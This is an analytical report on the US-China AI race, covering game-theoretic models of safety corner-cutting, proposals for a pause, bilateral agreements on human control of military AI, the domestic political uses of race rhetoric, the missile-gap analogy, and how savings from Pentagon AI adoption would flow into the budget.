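More rivals make disaster more likely in nearly every version of the model. The exception is when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. If the relative importance of capability (μ) is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and just over 1 per cent with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and five teams are unlikely to all be weak.

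Armstrong and colleagues modelled an AI race and were surprised by the effect of teams knowing each other's capabilities. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team wins, but its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. At full enmity, a team that leads by 0.3 sets its safety at 0.3 and runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster, because any more caution would let a reckless runner-up overtake it. At half the enmity, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6.

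In this model, a close race is therefore more dangerous. If American AI models are only two or three months ahead of Chinese ones, as Graylin estimates, and companies publish their test scores within hours of a release, the race between the two countries is the kind the model treats as unsafe. The model also assumes a prize for coming first, so it fits a race to superintelligence much better than it fits the Pentagon's adoption of chatbots or of Maven. Both countries' armed forces can adopt targeting software, and either can have an accident with it.

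Later work qualifies the finding about knowledge. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled states that want to deploy a powerful and dangerous military technology. They found that states compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but have more reason to cut corners on safety when they learn that they are close. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely, which is the kind of race Hegseth's "speed wins" describes.

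### Whether a rival can see the other stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms and focuses on whether each firm knows its rival has stopped, rather than how strong the rival is. Each firm advances its technology until it chooses to stop, and it cannot start again. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The risk of a disaster that ends all profits depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is. Fudenberg and Koh write about companies but note that the model may also apply to the United States and China.

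While the risk of disaster is low, each firm prefers to continue whatever the other does, but when it is high, each prefers to stop if the other stops too. The firms' problem then changes from competition to coordination, much as the prisoner's dilemma became a stag hunt when accidents became more damaging. Suppose another year of work would raise a firm's profits by 8 per cent if its rival stopped. The firm would continue if the chance of disaster that year were 5 per cent, but would rather stop if it were 8 per cent or more.

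If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the first can stop knowing that the other will follow, and neither goes beyond that point. They may still go further than a firm without a competitor would, because each counts on gains that its rival's progress will partly cancel.

If a firm learns very late that its rival has stopped, racing until disaster becomes a stable outcome, because a firm that stops gets nothing in return for a long time. Both firms also race until disaster if each thinks the other is probably the kind that never stops, even though both would have preferred to stop. With moderate trust, they could either both stop at once or race until disaster. Faster detection mostly helps, but it can also tempt a firm to wait for its rival to stop first.

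A government's promise to stop is less reliable than a stop in this model, because governments can restart a programme. The model also assumes that the danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so it has little bearing on a faulty targeting system. It is directly relevant to proposals to pause the building of more powerful AI systems, and it implies that such a pause would need enough trust at the start and a way to find out quickly if the other side cheats.

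### Danzig on accidents

Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, raised a similar worry without using a model in *Technology Roulette* (2018), written for the Center for a New American Security. He accepts that the US military should want better technology than its rivals have, but argues that "superiority is not synonymous with security". A stronger force deters attacks, but deterrence does not prevent accidents. New technology also spreads to other countries soon after its invention, and some of them will take less care with it.

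Danzig argued that the more successfully the United States innovates, the more often it will lose control of something it or somebody else has built. He based this on experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and computer networks, and he did not think anyone could reliably estimate the risk. This weakens his argument, because a defence secretary cannot tell from it how much speed to give up. His practical advice is easier to use. He wanted the military to plan for accidents as seriously as for attacks, to design systems that fail without doing much damage, and to help its opponents keep control of theirs.

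The Pentagon has not put much effort into AI safety. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the division responsible for using AI safely and responsibly. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), the division had filled three of its ten posts by February, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan were unfinished in April. A council meant to share lessons between parts of the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

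The race does not explain all of this. The council stopped meeting more than a year before Hegseth's memorandum, and officials told the auditors that other work had got in the way and that a reorganisation made hiring unlikely. Still, a department that ranked accidents as highly as Danzig did would probably have filled more than three posts. Danzig does not oppose military AI. In a later interview, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he argues that the Pentagon's rigid structure leads it to underweight AI and cyber.

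### "Unilateral disarmament"

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. That month, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI also supported a slowdown while researchers and regulators developed better safeguards. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development until safeguards were in place. He has also urged Trump and Xi to negotiate a pause.

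Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, rejected the idea the same day, hours before Xi was due to arrive in the United States. He accepted that AI carries risks but said "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. He also said the American technology industry was ahead and would remain so. Trump has also argued that China would benefit from American restrictions.

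Stanley was right about restraint by one side, since holding back alone is the worst result in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. If its payoff were −2 instead of the 1 in the table, a country in a stag hunt would need to be more than 80 per cent sure that its rival would also hold back before doing so itself. On Graylin's estimate of the American lead, a three-month slowdown would be enough to lose it. But Stanley's reply does not answer the case for a joint slowdown, and a pause in building new models would not have stopped the Pentagon from adopting existing ones.

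The more serious objection is that neither side could check whether the other was keeping a joint promise. Amodei made this point himself at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, when he said he would prefer a mutual slowdown but thought an enforceable agreement very hard to reach. The race also has more than two parties. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 programmes working on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not bind the least careful programmes, although few of the 72 could afford the computers that leading models now need.

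The strength of the objection depends on what the two sides agree to limit. Intelligence agencies have a fair chance of detecting a large secret project to train a leading model, because it needs so many chips and so much electricity. They would almost certainly miss a Chinese brigade changing its drones' software or an American command shortening its tests. A pause in training leading models is therefore easier to verify than restraint in military use, and it is military use that the Pentagon controls.

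### What the two governments have agreed

The rivalry has left room for some cooperation. American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. On 16 November that year, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government gave up much by promising this, since each already wants to control its own weapons, and nobody can check whether they keep the promise. It still has some value, because a country that fears a surprise attack has a reason to automate its retaliation. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, so that it could strike back even if its leaders were dead.

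Trump and Xi went further in Washington in September 2026. Both governments' accounts, quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The accounts differ on the name. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The incident channel is close to the agreed reporting systems that Danzig recommended in 2018.

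The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent described the agenda in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Such exchanges suit rivals because a method for finding dangerous faults in a model need not reveal how to build a better one.

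Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting advanced chips remotely, and China objected. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Trump also spoke against global regulation of AI at the same gathering (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

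The military part of the outcome rests on Bessent's interview with CNBC the next day. He said both presidents agreed that people should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence. Later he gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A general who orders a campaign and then lets software choose every target would satisfy the second wording but not the first. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from Chinese state media, reports Xi's more general position that AI should always remain under human control.

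Even the broader wording may not do much. Danzig thought keeping people "in the loop" was of little benefit and that the benefit was declining. On the first day of the Iran campaign, Central Command's software helped produce about one target every minute and a half. At that rate, a person can be involved in decisions without having time to question them.

Bessent said competition over AI would not affect the agreement. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The warning channel will be useful if both sides use it in a crisis, but in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the two defence ministers.

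## What race language does in domestic politics

The main audience for American talk of an AI race is domestic, though officials in Beijing hear it too. Congress sets the Pentagon's budget, Congress and the states write the rules for AI companies, and voters elect the legislators. Race framing, which describes AI as a contest with China that one side wins and the other loses, gives all of them a reason to favour more spending and less regulation.

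### Who uses it

*Mainframes* (2020), by CSET, the Georgetown centre that also studied the PLA's purchases, examined more than 4,000 English-language articles from a seven-year period. The number of articles describing AI as a competition rose, but their share of all AI articles fell. The people who used this idea to urge action were most often from the technology industry, the Senate or the Pentagon. Such appeals were more common in Defense One, which publishes opinion as well as news, than in the news agency Reuters.

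In 2021 CSET reported on a search of more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 for four descriptions of AI: a competition, a source of killer robots, an economic gold rush and the end of work. Competition was the most common. The search predates ChatGPT and Hegseth's memorandum, and it didn't measure whether the articles changed anyone's mind.

In Congress, members of both parties describe AI as a race against China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican who said the country was "in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence". At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". At the same hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

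### Contracts and subsidies

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that talk of an AI race with China serves those companies. Its *US-China AI Race* (2023) describes how industry and national security figures used the race to resist regulation and win state support for large-scale AI. By 2025, the institute thought the race argument had moved beyond deregulation to investment, subsidies and export controls. OpenAI had also made a national security case for letting AI companies train models on copyrighted work.

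AI companies have used race language with both government officials and financial analysts. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts a New Yorker report that OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI's suggestions to the Trump administration for the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, and in every proposal. In February 2025 Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told Wall Street analysts who advise investors on Palantir's shares, "We are in an AI arms race" (Povolny 2025, *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*).

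Funding for military AI rose following talk of a race with China, though this does not prove that the talk caused the increase. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31 per cent a year. Scale AI won a $249 million contract in 2022. But AI also improved a great deal in those years, and the Pentagon would probably have bought more of it even without talk of a race.

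Race framing does not help every company. The same rivalry is the basis for controls on chip exports, and the AI Now Institute notes that these controls left Nvidia and Oracle "deeply unhappy" by closing off a large market. Nvidia responded by redefining winning the race as selling American technology to the world.

### The race as an argument against laws

In 2018, photographers captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2021, a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook called several antitrust bills a danger to national security. According to the AI Now Institute, twelve former senior security officials signed a similar letter, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies.

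Companies then used the argument against AI laws. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned Californians in 2024 that a bill called SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer. The bill would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), describes how supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws argued in 2025 that a patchwork of rules would slow America down.

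Speakers have used contradictory accounts of China to argue against regulation in the US. The US Chamber of Commerce argued that a federal privacy law could hurt American firms in a race with China. AI Now Institute says such arguments portray China as almost free of regulation. But China has passed data protection laws and punished Alibaba and Tencent under its antitrust rules. In the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, some witnesses instead presented China as an example of too much regulation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) quotes Rijul Gupta, who runs DeepMedia AI, cautioning senators against copying China's regulations.

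Arbel and Tokson accept that an American lead in AI is worth having, but they object to treating that lead as a reason to skip the comparison of costs and benefits that governments make for drugs, toxic chemicals and cars. If a safety test delays an American company by a month, that comparison would weigh the harm from the delay against the harm a dangerous model could do. Describing AI development as a race makes the harm from delay look unlimited, so estimating the harm from the model seems unnecessary.

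It is harder to show that the race argument wins votes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but his stated objection was that the bill singled out models by their size instead of by how risky their use was. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the ban on state AI laws from the "One Big Beautiful Bill", the same law that gave defence extra money. Supporters could use the race argument for both measures, but senators accepted only the defence money. Governors and state lawmakers of both parties had lobbied hard against the ban, and defence spending faces little opposition in Congress regardless of China. Trump later pursued much the same aim as the ban by executive order.

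### Whether the talk creates the race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University warned that talk of an AI race might help cause one. They treated the narrative and an actual race as separate sources of risk, including the risk that developers cut corners. They also accepted that the talk reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a small pool of researchers and China announcing its ambitions for global leadership.

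Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, concluding that the story of a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. Writing with Kristy Loke in The Wire China, he argues that the race to artificial general intelligence is between American companies, which use the prospect of a Chinese breakthrough to justify it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the reasoning behind this view, that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win."

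Arbel and Tokson explain how a fictional race could become real. They call the race metaphor a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true through the actions it inspires, in this case by setting off a security dilemma.

The claim that talk of a race helps cause one is in some tension with the claim that China is not racing to superintelligence. American officials and executives have talked about a race since China published its AI plan in 2017, so if China is still not racing to superintelligence, nine years of talk have not yet produced that race. China's "AI Plus" plan of 2025 does not mention artificial general intelligence. Its five-year plan of March 2026 mentions it only as something to "explore", according to Transformer.

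The critics could reply that the effect is slow, or that it appears first in weaker support for caution. Transformer has one piece of evidence for this from Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, who was at a meeting in Shanghai when the White House released its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant told the group that the plan's opening line about a race for "global dominance" made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. This is a single remark, but the mechanism is believable, and people arguing for caution in Washington have the same trouble.

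Much of this criticism comes from a small group of people. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the 2018 paper, the article in The Wire China and the research behind Transformer's account. His conclusion may still be right, but the sources that repeat it should not count as separate confirmation.

### Chinese people as a threat

Kerry McInerney, another Cambridge researcher, examines how talk of an AI race affects people of Chinese descent. In *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024) she argues that it revives the old idea that East and West are opposed civilisations that cannot work together, along with the "Yellow Peril", the Western fear of conquest or domination by Asian people. Her examples include an American journalist who attributed China's supposed advantage in AI to Confucian docility about surveillance, and an Air Force general who said in 2023 that American military AI had a moral compass because the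 United States was a "Judeo-Christian society".

McInerney fears that suspicion of the Chinese government will become suspicion of Chinese people. In 1982, when American car makers were losing sales to Japan, two car workers in Detroit beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American, to death. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. MIT Technology Review found that it grew to include almost any case connected with China, and that 88 per cent of the people charged were of Chinese heritage.

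She gathered her material from daily news alerts in 2022 and 2023, choosing articles by their headlines and concentrating on the American media. Her sample shows that such language exists, but not how common it is or whether talk about AI caused the China Initiative, which began in 2018, only a year after that talk took off. Her weakest example is Paul Scharre, whom she criticises for comparing an arms race to the evolution of competing animals. She thinks the comparison risks echoing theories of biological difference between races, but biologists use "arms race" for contests such as those between predators and prey, and Scharre was explaining how each side's gains push the other to adapt.

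The political use of this suspicion is easier to document. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on the dangers of AI with two Chinese scholars, and conservative critics accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* cites WIRED's finding that a group backed by technology figures had paid influencers to portray China as a technological threat. It also describes a theory that Chinese propaganda was behind local opposition to data centres. Experts told Semafor the theory was far-fetched, because Chinese state media tend to amplify existing American arguments.

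Race framing also directly harms the Pentagon if it drives away researchers born in China. American AI laboratories employ many of them, and a military that wants AI quickly needs them to stay.

### What it does to public opinion

There appears to be no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 that tests whether describing military spending or AI regulation as part of a race with China changes how many people support it. Such an experiment would be simple to run. Researchers could describe a policy as part of the race to a randomly chosen half of the people in a survey, describe it neutrally to the rest, and compare support in the two halves.

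The closest is several years old. In 2018 the Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford University, surveyed 2,000 Americans, and GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports the results. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. Some people then read nothing more, and the others read one of three short news articles:

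| Article | Whose words it quoted | Effect on support for investing in military AI |
|---|---|---|
| The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China | A senior national security official | Little |
| An arms race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war | Elon Musk | Cut it by 27 per cent |
| An arms race could raise that risk, and AI should serve all people | Stephen Hawking | Little |

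The message closest to the Pentagon's own case barely changed participants' views, perhaps because the introduction had already told all of them about a race. Because every participant saw the word "race", the experiment cannot show what effect the word has.

The 27 per cent needs caution too. Musk's article and Hawking's made much the same argument about war, but only Musk's changed opinions on military investment. Perhaps people trusted Musk more, or perhaps it was chance. The survey ran six tests, comparing three articles on two questions. If none of the articles had any effect and the tests were independent, at least one test would still have about a one in four chance of looking significant at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

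Respondents' views on investing in military AI were almost unrelated to their views on working with China (a correlation of −0.05), so they did not treat rivalry and cooperation as opposites. Fifty-two per cent rated China's AI research above average or best in the world, compared with 46 per cent for American research. Many therefore already saw China as at least an equal.

Ordinary opinion polls have asked about the race more recently, and the results depend on the question. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that public opinion broadly matches the White House's account of a competitive race, and that people more familiar with AI tools care more about American leadership. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, Pew Research Center (2026) found that only 22 per cent thought it was not too important or not at all important for the United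 States to lead the world in developing AI.

Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 most American voters preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, describes a survey for an artists' campaign that also found more support for safeguards than for leading China. The campaign wants such safeguards, which may have influenced its choice of questions.

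These findings are consistent if most people want to lead, but not at the expense of everything else. They give little support to politicians who say voters will not accept rules that slow AI down. But people answering a poll are asked to weigh the two aims calmly, while a politician's speech or television advertisement usually mentions only one.

### The missile gap

The United States has badly misjudged a race before. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach America, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A committee advising President Dwight Eisenhower warned in November that American bombers could soon be almost defenceless against Soviet missiles. It recommended about $44 billion in extra spending over five years.

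American intelligence agencies estimated in 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. The columnist Joseph Alsop predicted 1,000 Soviet missiles in 1961 against 70 American ones. John F. Kennedy, then a senator, took up the "missile gap" in 1958 and campaigned on it for president in 1960. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, argued for higher estimates of the Soviet force, while the Army and Navy argued for lower ones.

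Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap, but some of his evidence came from secret spy flights. In August 1960 an American satellite returned its first photographs of Soviet territory. A new estimate in September 1961 put the Soviet force at between 10 and 25 launchers, and historians now think the true number was about half a dozen. The United States was already ahead, with several dozen long-range missiles on land and dozens of shorter-range ones on submarines.

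Eisenhower had already expanded the missile programmes and agreed to put medium-range missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey. In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no missile gap. Seven weeks later Kennedy asked Congress to speed up construction of missile submarines and double production capacity for Minuteman missiles. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minutemen and 41 missile submarines.

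Not all of this was waste. The submarines were hard for an enemy to find, so they gave the United States less reason to fire first in a crisis. The missiles in Turkey, by contrast, were easy to destroy and close to the Soviet border, and Kennedy secretly agreed to remove them to end the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. The Soviet Union then built so many missiles that by 1970 it had more land-based intercontinental ones than the United States. The crisis and Soviet ambitions help explain that buildup, but so does the American lead. The race began with a false estimate and then became real, which is the best historical support for the claim that talk of a race can create one.

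### When the rival was real

Britain in the 1930s offers the opposite lesson. In November 1934 Winston Churchill warned Parliament that the German air force would equal Britain's within about a year and be nearly twice its size by 1937. The government's spokesman, Stanley Baldwin, denied that Germany was catching up so fast. In March 1935 Hitler told British ministers that Germany had already reached parity. He was boasting, as the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev later did about his missiles. But German factories were producing aircraft quickly, and in May Baldwin admitted that his estimate of the future had been "completely wrong".

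Britain's alarm was justified, but the government still had to decide what to buy. The Air Staff wanted bombers above all, but at the end of 1937 ministers gave priority to fighters, partly because they were cheaper. By 1939 Britain also had a chain of radar stations along its coast. In 1940 the fighters and radar kept the German air force from winning control of the sky. If the government had only considered how to match the number of German aircraft, it might have bought the wrong ones.

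China's factories, ships and missiles are real, as Germany's were in its time. The race argument about China's military AI is closer to the missile gap, because it depends on what China might soon have. In 1960 a satellite could settle the question by checking Soviet launch sites, but software is much harder to check, so a mistaken estimate of Chinese AI could last much longer than the four years the missile gap did.

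### Replies to the critics

Defenders of race framing can point out that a claim may serve someone's interest and still be true. Churchill was out of office and wanted to return, but the German air force he warned about was real. So claims made by interested witnesses should be checked. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. CSET had estimated that the two countries' military spending on AI was about equal in 2020. The figures may cover different years or kinds of spending, but Wang's company was selling AI to the Pentagon, and he should have had to explain the difference.

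The critics have interests too. AI Now campaigns for tighter regulation. Transformer's article says CSET and RAND were among the organisations that shaped the Biden administration's race with China, and Transformer's main funder also backed both.

A second defence is that rivalry brings funding for things the critics want. After Sputnik, Congress passed a law to support the teaching of science, mathematics and languages, and more than tripled the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, from $40 million to $134 million in one year. Trump's AI Action Plan emphasised winning but also called for research on how AI models work and how to control them, though the plan itself does not fund that research. *Regulate or Compete?* argues that the American lead is large enough for the country to set safety rules without losing it, an argument that weakens as the lead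 shrinks. Still, presenting AI safety as a way to beat China may win votes from senators who would never support it for its own sake.

Finally, most critics of the word "race" accept that avoiding it does not remove China as a competitor. Keegan McBride's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* calls for the United States to spread AI through its economy and government faster. It warns that China's influence will grow as other countries adopt Chinese technology, and that danger does not depend on what American politicians call the competition.

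Milder language does not guarantee milder policy. Biden's officials publicly spoke mostly of "competition" and of managing AI's risks. In private, according to the Axios report that Transformer cites, they calculated every move to keep China from getting there first. They restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out and almost three years before the White House published a plan called *Winning the Race*.

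## What it means for automation to free resources

The claim that automation frees resources concerns money and people the Pentagon already has, whereas talk of a race helps it win new money from Congress. Several things have to happen before an hour saved by AI can contribute to a new missile.

### From an hour to a missile

Imagine a Navy supply office where 40 people each use AI to save an hour a week. Together they save 40 hours, which is one person's working week. The Navy can turn that into a weapon only if every link in this chain holds:

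| Link | What has to happen in the office | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| The task takes fewer hours | Staff finish sooner, even after checking the AI's work | Checking and correcting use up the time |
| The hours add up to a post | Managers reorganise so that 39 people can do the work of 40 | Everyone has a spare hour, but nobody has a spare week |
| The post goes or moves | The office leaves a vacancy unfilled or sends someone elsewhere | Personnel rules, or new work that fills the gap |
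| The money comes free | The office's budget falls by the cost of the post | The office spends the money on something else |
| The money buys another capability | The Navy and Congress put it into a weapon | Budget rules, or Congress has other plans |

Losses at each step multiply. Suppose two-thirds of the saved hours remain after checking, half of those add up to whole posts, and managers close half of those posts. Only a sixth of the saved hours then become money that could be spent on weapons. These fractions are invented, but a large saving in hours can easily become a small saving in money this way.

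The office could also skip the last two steps by giving the spare person a different job. That might well help the Navy, but it would not free any money.

### Hours, avoided costs and cash

Officials use the word "savings" for three different things.

**Staff-hours saved** are the working hours a task no longer takes. The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces with fuel, food and spare parts, automated some of its personnel work. Its officials said this cut manual tasks by 30 per cent and freed staff for more valuable work, according to the Government Accountability Office report *Civilian Workforce* (2026). They did not say how many hours or dollars this saved. The agency had also lost personnel staff, so some of the freed time may have gone into covering for them.

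**Cost avoidance** is future spending that the Pentagon no longer needs. The Defense Health Agency, which runs the military's hospitals, used this argument in 2025 to keep some of its staff, saying that losing them would send more patients to outside providers and raise costs. AI could avoid the same costs if it let military doctors see more patients. But the saving can only be estimated, because nobody can observe what the agency would have spent otherwise. It also frees no money unless the agency had already budgeted for the outside care.

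A **cashable saving** is a cut in spending that leaves money for something else. Hegseth's cuts to the Pentagon's testing office were meant to save money in this way, though AI did not replace the testers.

Most of the benefits of AI that officials cite are savings in staff-hours. In the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*, an official cites "numerous anecdotes" of people saving thousands of hours with GenAI.mil. Nine thousand hours is about what five people work in a year.

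### Rules about money

Congress divides the Pentagon's budget into separate appropriations, and federal law forbids spending an appropriation on anything but its stated purpose. If the Navy no longer needs an accountant whose salary comes from operation and maintenance, it can spend that money on fuel, repairs or training, which the same appropriation covers. It cannot use the money to buy a missile, because missiles come under procurement.

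The savings claim is therefore easier to believe for training and repairs than for new weapons. The time available to use any savings also varies, because operation and maintenance money usually expires after one year, while money for most weapons lasts three years and money for ships lasts five.

The Pentagon can move some money between appropriations during the year, up to a general limit set by Congress. In recent years the limit has been about $6 billion to $8 billion, less than 1 per cent of the budget. The money must go to a higher priority that arises from an unforeseen military requirement, so a destroyer that the Navy has planned for years would be unlikely to qualify. The money also cannot go to anything Congress has already refused to fund.

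The more permanent route is to ask Congress for less operation and maintenance money and more procurement money in a later budget. According to GAO, the planning, programming and budgeting that come before any spending take about two and a half years. At that pace, a saving that an office noticed in June 2026 would first affect the budget for fiscal 2029, which begins in October 2028. It could happen sooner if officials made late changes to a budget. Congress could also refuse the change or take the saving out of defence.

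Office managers have little reason to report savings from automation, because doing so may shrink their budget the next year, and they can keep the money by finding new work for their staff. Hegseth's Joint Acceleration Reserve could help him collect savings that offices do not volunteer, but he cannot use it to get around limits that Congress has set in law. The money would also be hard to trace, since the Pentagon has never passed a full audit (Rogelberg, 2026, *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*).

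### Rules about people

Every year Congress authorises an end strength for each service, which is the number of military personnel that service may have. The total for active duty is about 1.3 million. If software did the work of 500 Army clerks, the Army could retrain them to fly drones. It would then have more drone operators but the same number of personnel, so it would save no money.

Automating soldiers' work would save their pay only if the Army became smaller. Congress could authorise fewer soldiers, or the Army could fall short of the authorised number, as it did after missing its recruiting goals in 2022 and 2023. Few generals want a smaller army, so AI is more likely to change what soldiers do than how many there are.

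Congress does not set a yearly number for civilians, but it limits how the Pentagon can cut them. Under section 129a(b) of title 10 of the US Code, the defence secretary may not reduce planned civilian staffing without first analysing the effects on seven things:

- workload
- military force structure, meaning the number and type of units
- lethality
- readiness
- operational effectiveness
- stress on the military force
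- fully burdened costs, which include benefits and overheads as well as pay

The same section tells the Pentagon to put reducing risk ahead of reducing cost when it decides how many people it needs.

This has been a weak barrier in practice. GAO examined 14 parts of the Pentagon that had planned civilian cuts for fiscal 2023 to 2025, and officials from 11 of them said they had done the analysis. Only the Missile Defense Agency could produce documents covering all seven effects. Air Force officials said they had no such formal documents, and several organisations complained that nobody had told them when or how to do the analysis.

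Congress tightened the rule in the defence authorisation act for 2026. The Pentagon must now define the seven effects, and the duty also covers cuts or transfers of 50 or more employees outside the normal budget process. Some officials had thought that transferring a post to another office did not count as a reduction. The act also requires the Pentagon to tell Congress, including the members who represent the area, about layoffs of 50 or more employees, according to AFGE's *Department of Defense Issue Paper*. AFGE, the largest union of federal employees, wants to protect these jobs, as do most members of Congress with a military base in their district.

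None of this prohibits the Pentagon from cutting a post that AI has made unnecessary. An office that could show its workload had fallen would have a good answer to the first of the seven questions, and probably to several others. But it would need records of how long the work took before and after it adopted AI.

Contractors may be the easiest place to find cash, because neither end strength nor section 129a(b) protects their jobs. The Pentagon can pay for fewer hours if it pays a contractor by the hour, but under a fixed-price contract the contractor keeps any savings from working faster until the two sides negotiate a new contract.

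### A report to Congress in five hours

At an event on 12 June 2026, Emil Michael gave the best-known example of AI saving staff time. He described loading the source papers for a yearly report to Congress into an AI model and having it write a draft. He said a report that would take 200 hours of staff time would take five (Hudson Institute, *Winning the Innovation Competition*, 2026, event transcript).

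Rogelberg cited his example alongside a 2020 count of about 1,400 reports a year. Saving 195 hours on every report would save the Pentagon 273,000 hours a year. A full-time employee is paid for about 2,080 hours a year and works about 1,800 of them after holidays and leave, so the saving equals 131 to 152 staff-years. At an assumed cost of $150,000 a post, that is $20 million to $23 million.

This leaves out any checking beyond Michael's five hours. He didn't say whether those hours included it, and staff are supposed to review what the AI writes before they submit it, as TechRadar's *'Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can'* points out. A person who checks every figure against its source may need days. The table shows how much difference that would make:

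| Extra checking per report | Hours saved a year | Staff-years | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 273,000 | 131 to 152 | $20 million to $23 million |
| 40 hours | 217,000 | 104 to 121 | $16 million to $18 million |
| 100 hours | 133,000 | 64 to 74 | $10 million to $11 million |

Even the largest figure is less than 0.003 per cent of the $855.7 billion that Congress authorised for 2026. The "One Big Beautiful Bill" provided $5.4 billion for two destroyers, or $2.7 billion each. The savings from the reports would take more than a century to cover the price of one.

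The count of 1,400 is also shaky. It comes from GAO's *Defense Management* (2022), which lists 1,429 new reporting requirements for fiscal 2020. Some called for briefings instead of written reports. About two-thirds of the requirements in force were contingent, so a report was due only if some other event happened. If two-thirds of the 1,400 never fell due, the saving would be about $7 million, even with no extra checking. But the count excludes regular reports that Congress had ordered in earlier years.

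Michael's figure of 200 hours may be too low for some reports. The Department of Defense's *DoD Agency Financial Report* for fiscal 2025 cost $529,925 to produce, including $325,926 for labour. At $150,000 a post, that is a little over two staff-years, or roughly 20 times Michael's figure. The report is one of the largest the Pentagon writes, so its labour cost can serve as a rough upper limit for the others. If all 1,400 reports took that much labour and AI did all of it, the Pentagon would save about $456 million a year, or a sixth of the price of a destroyer.

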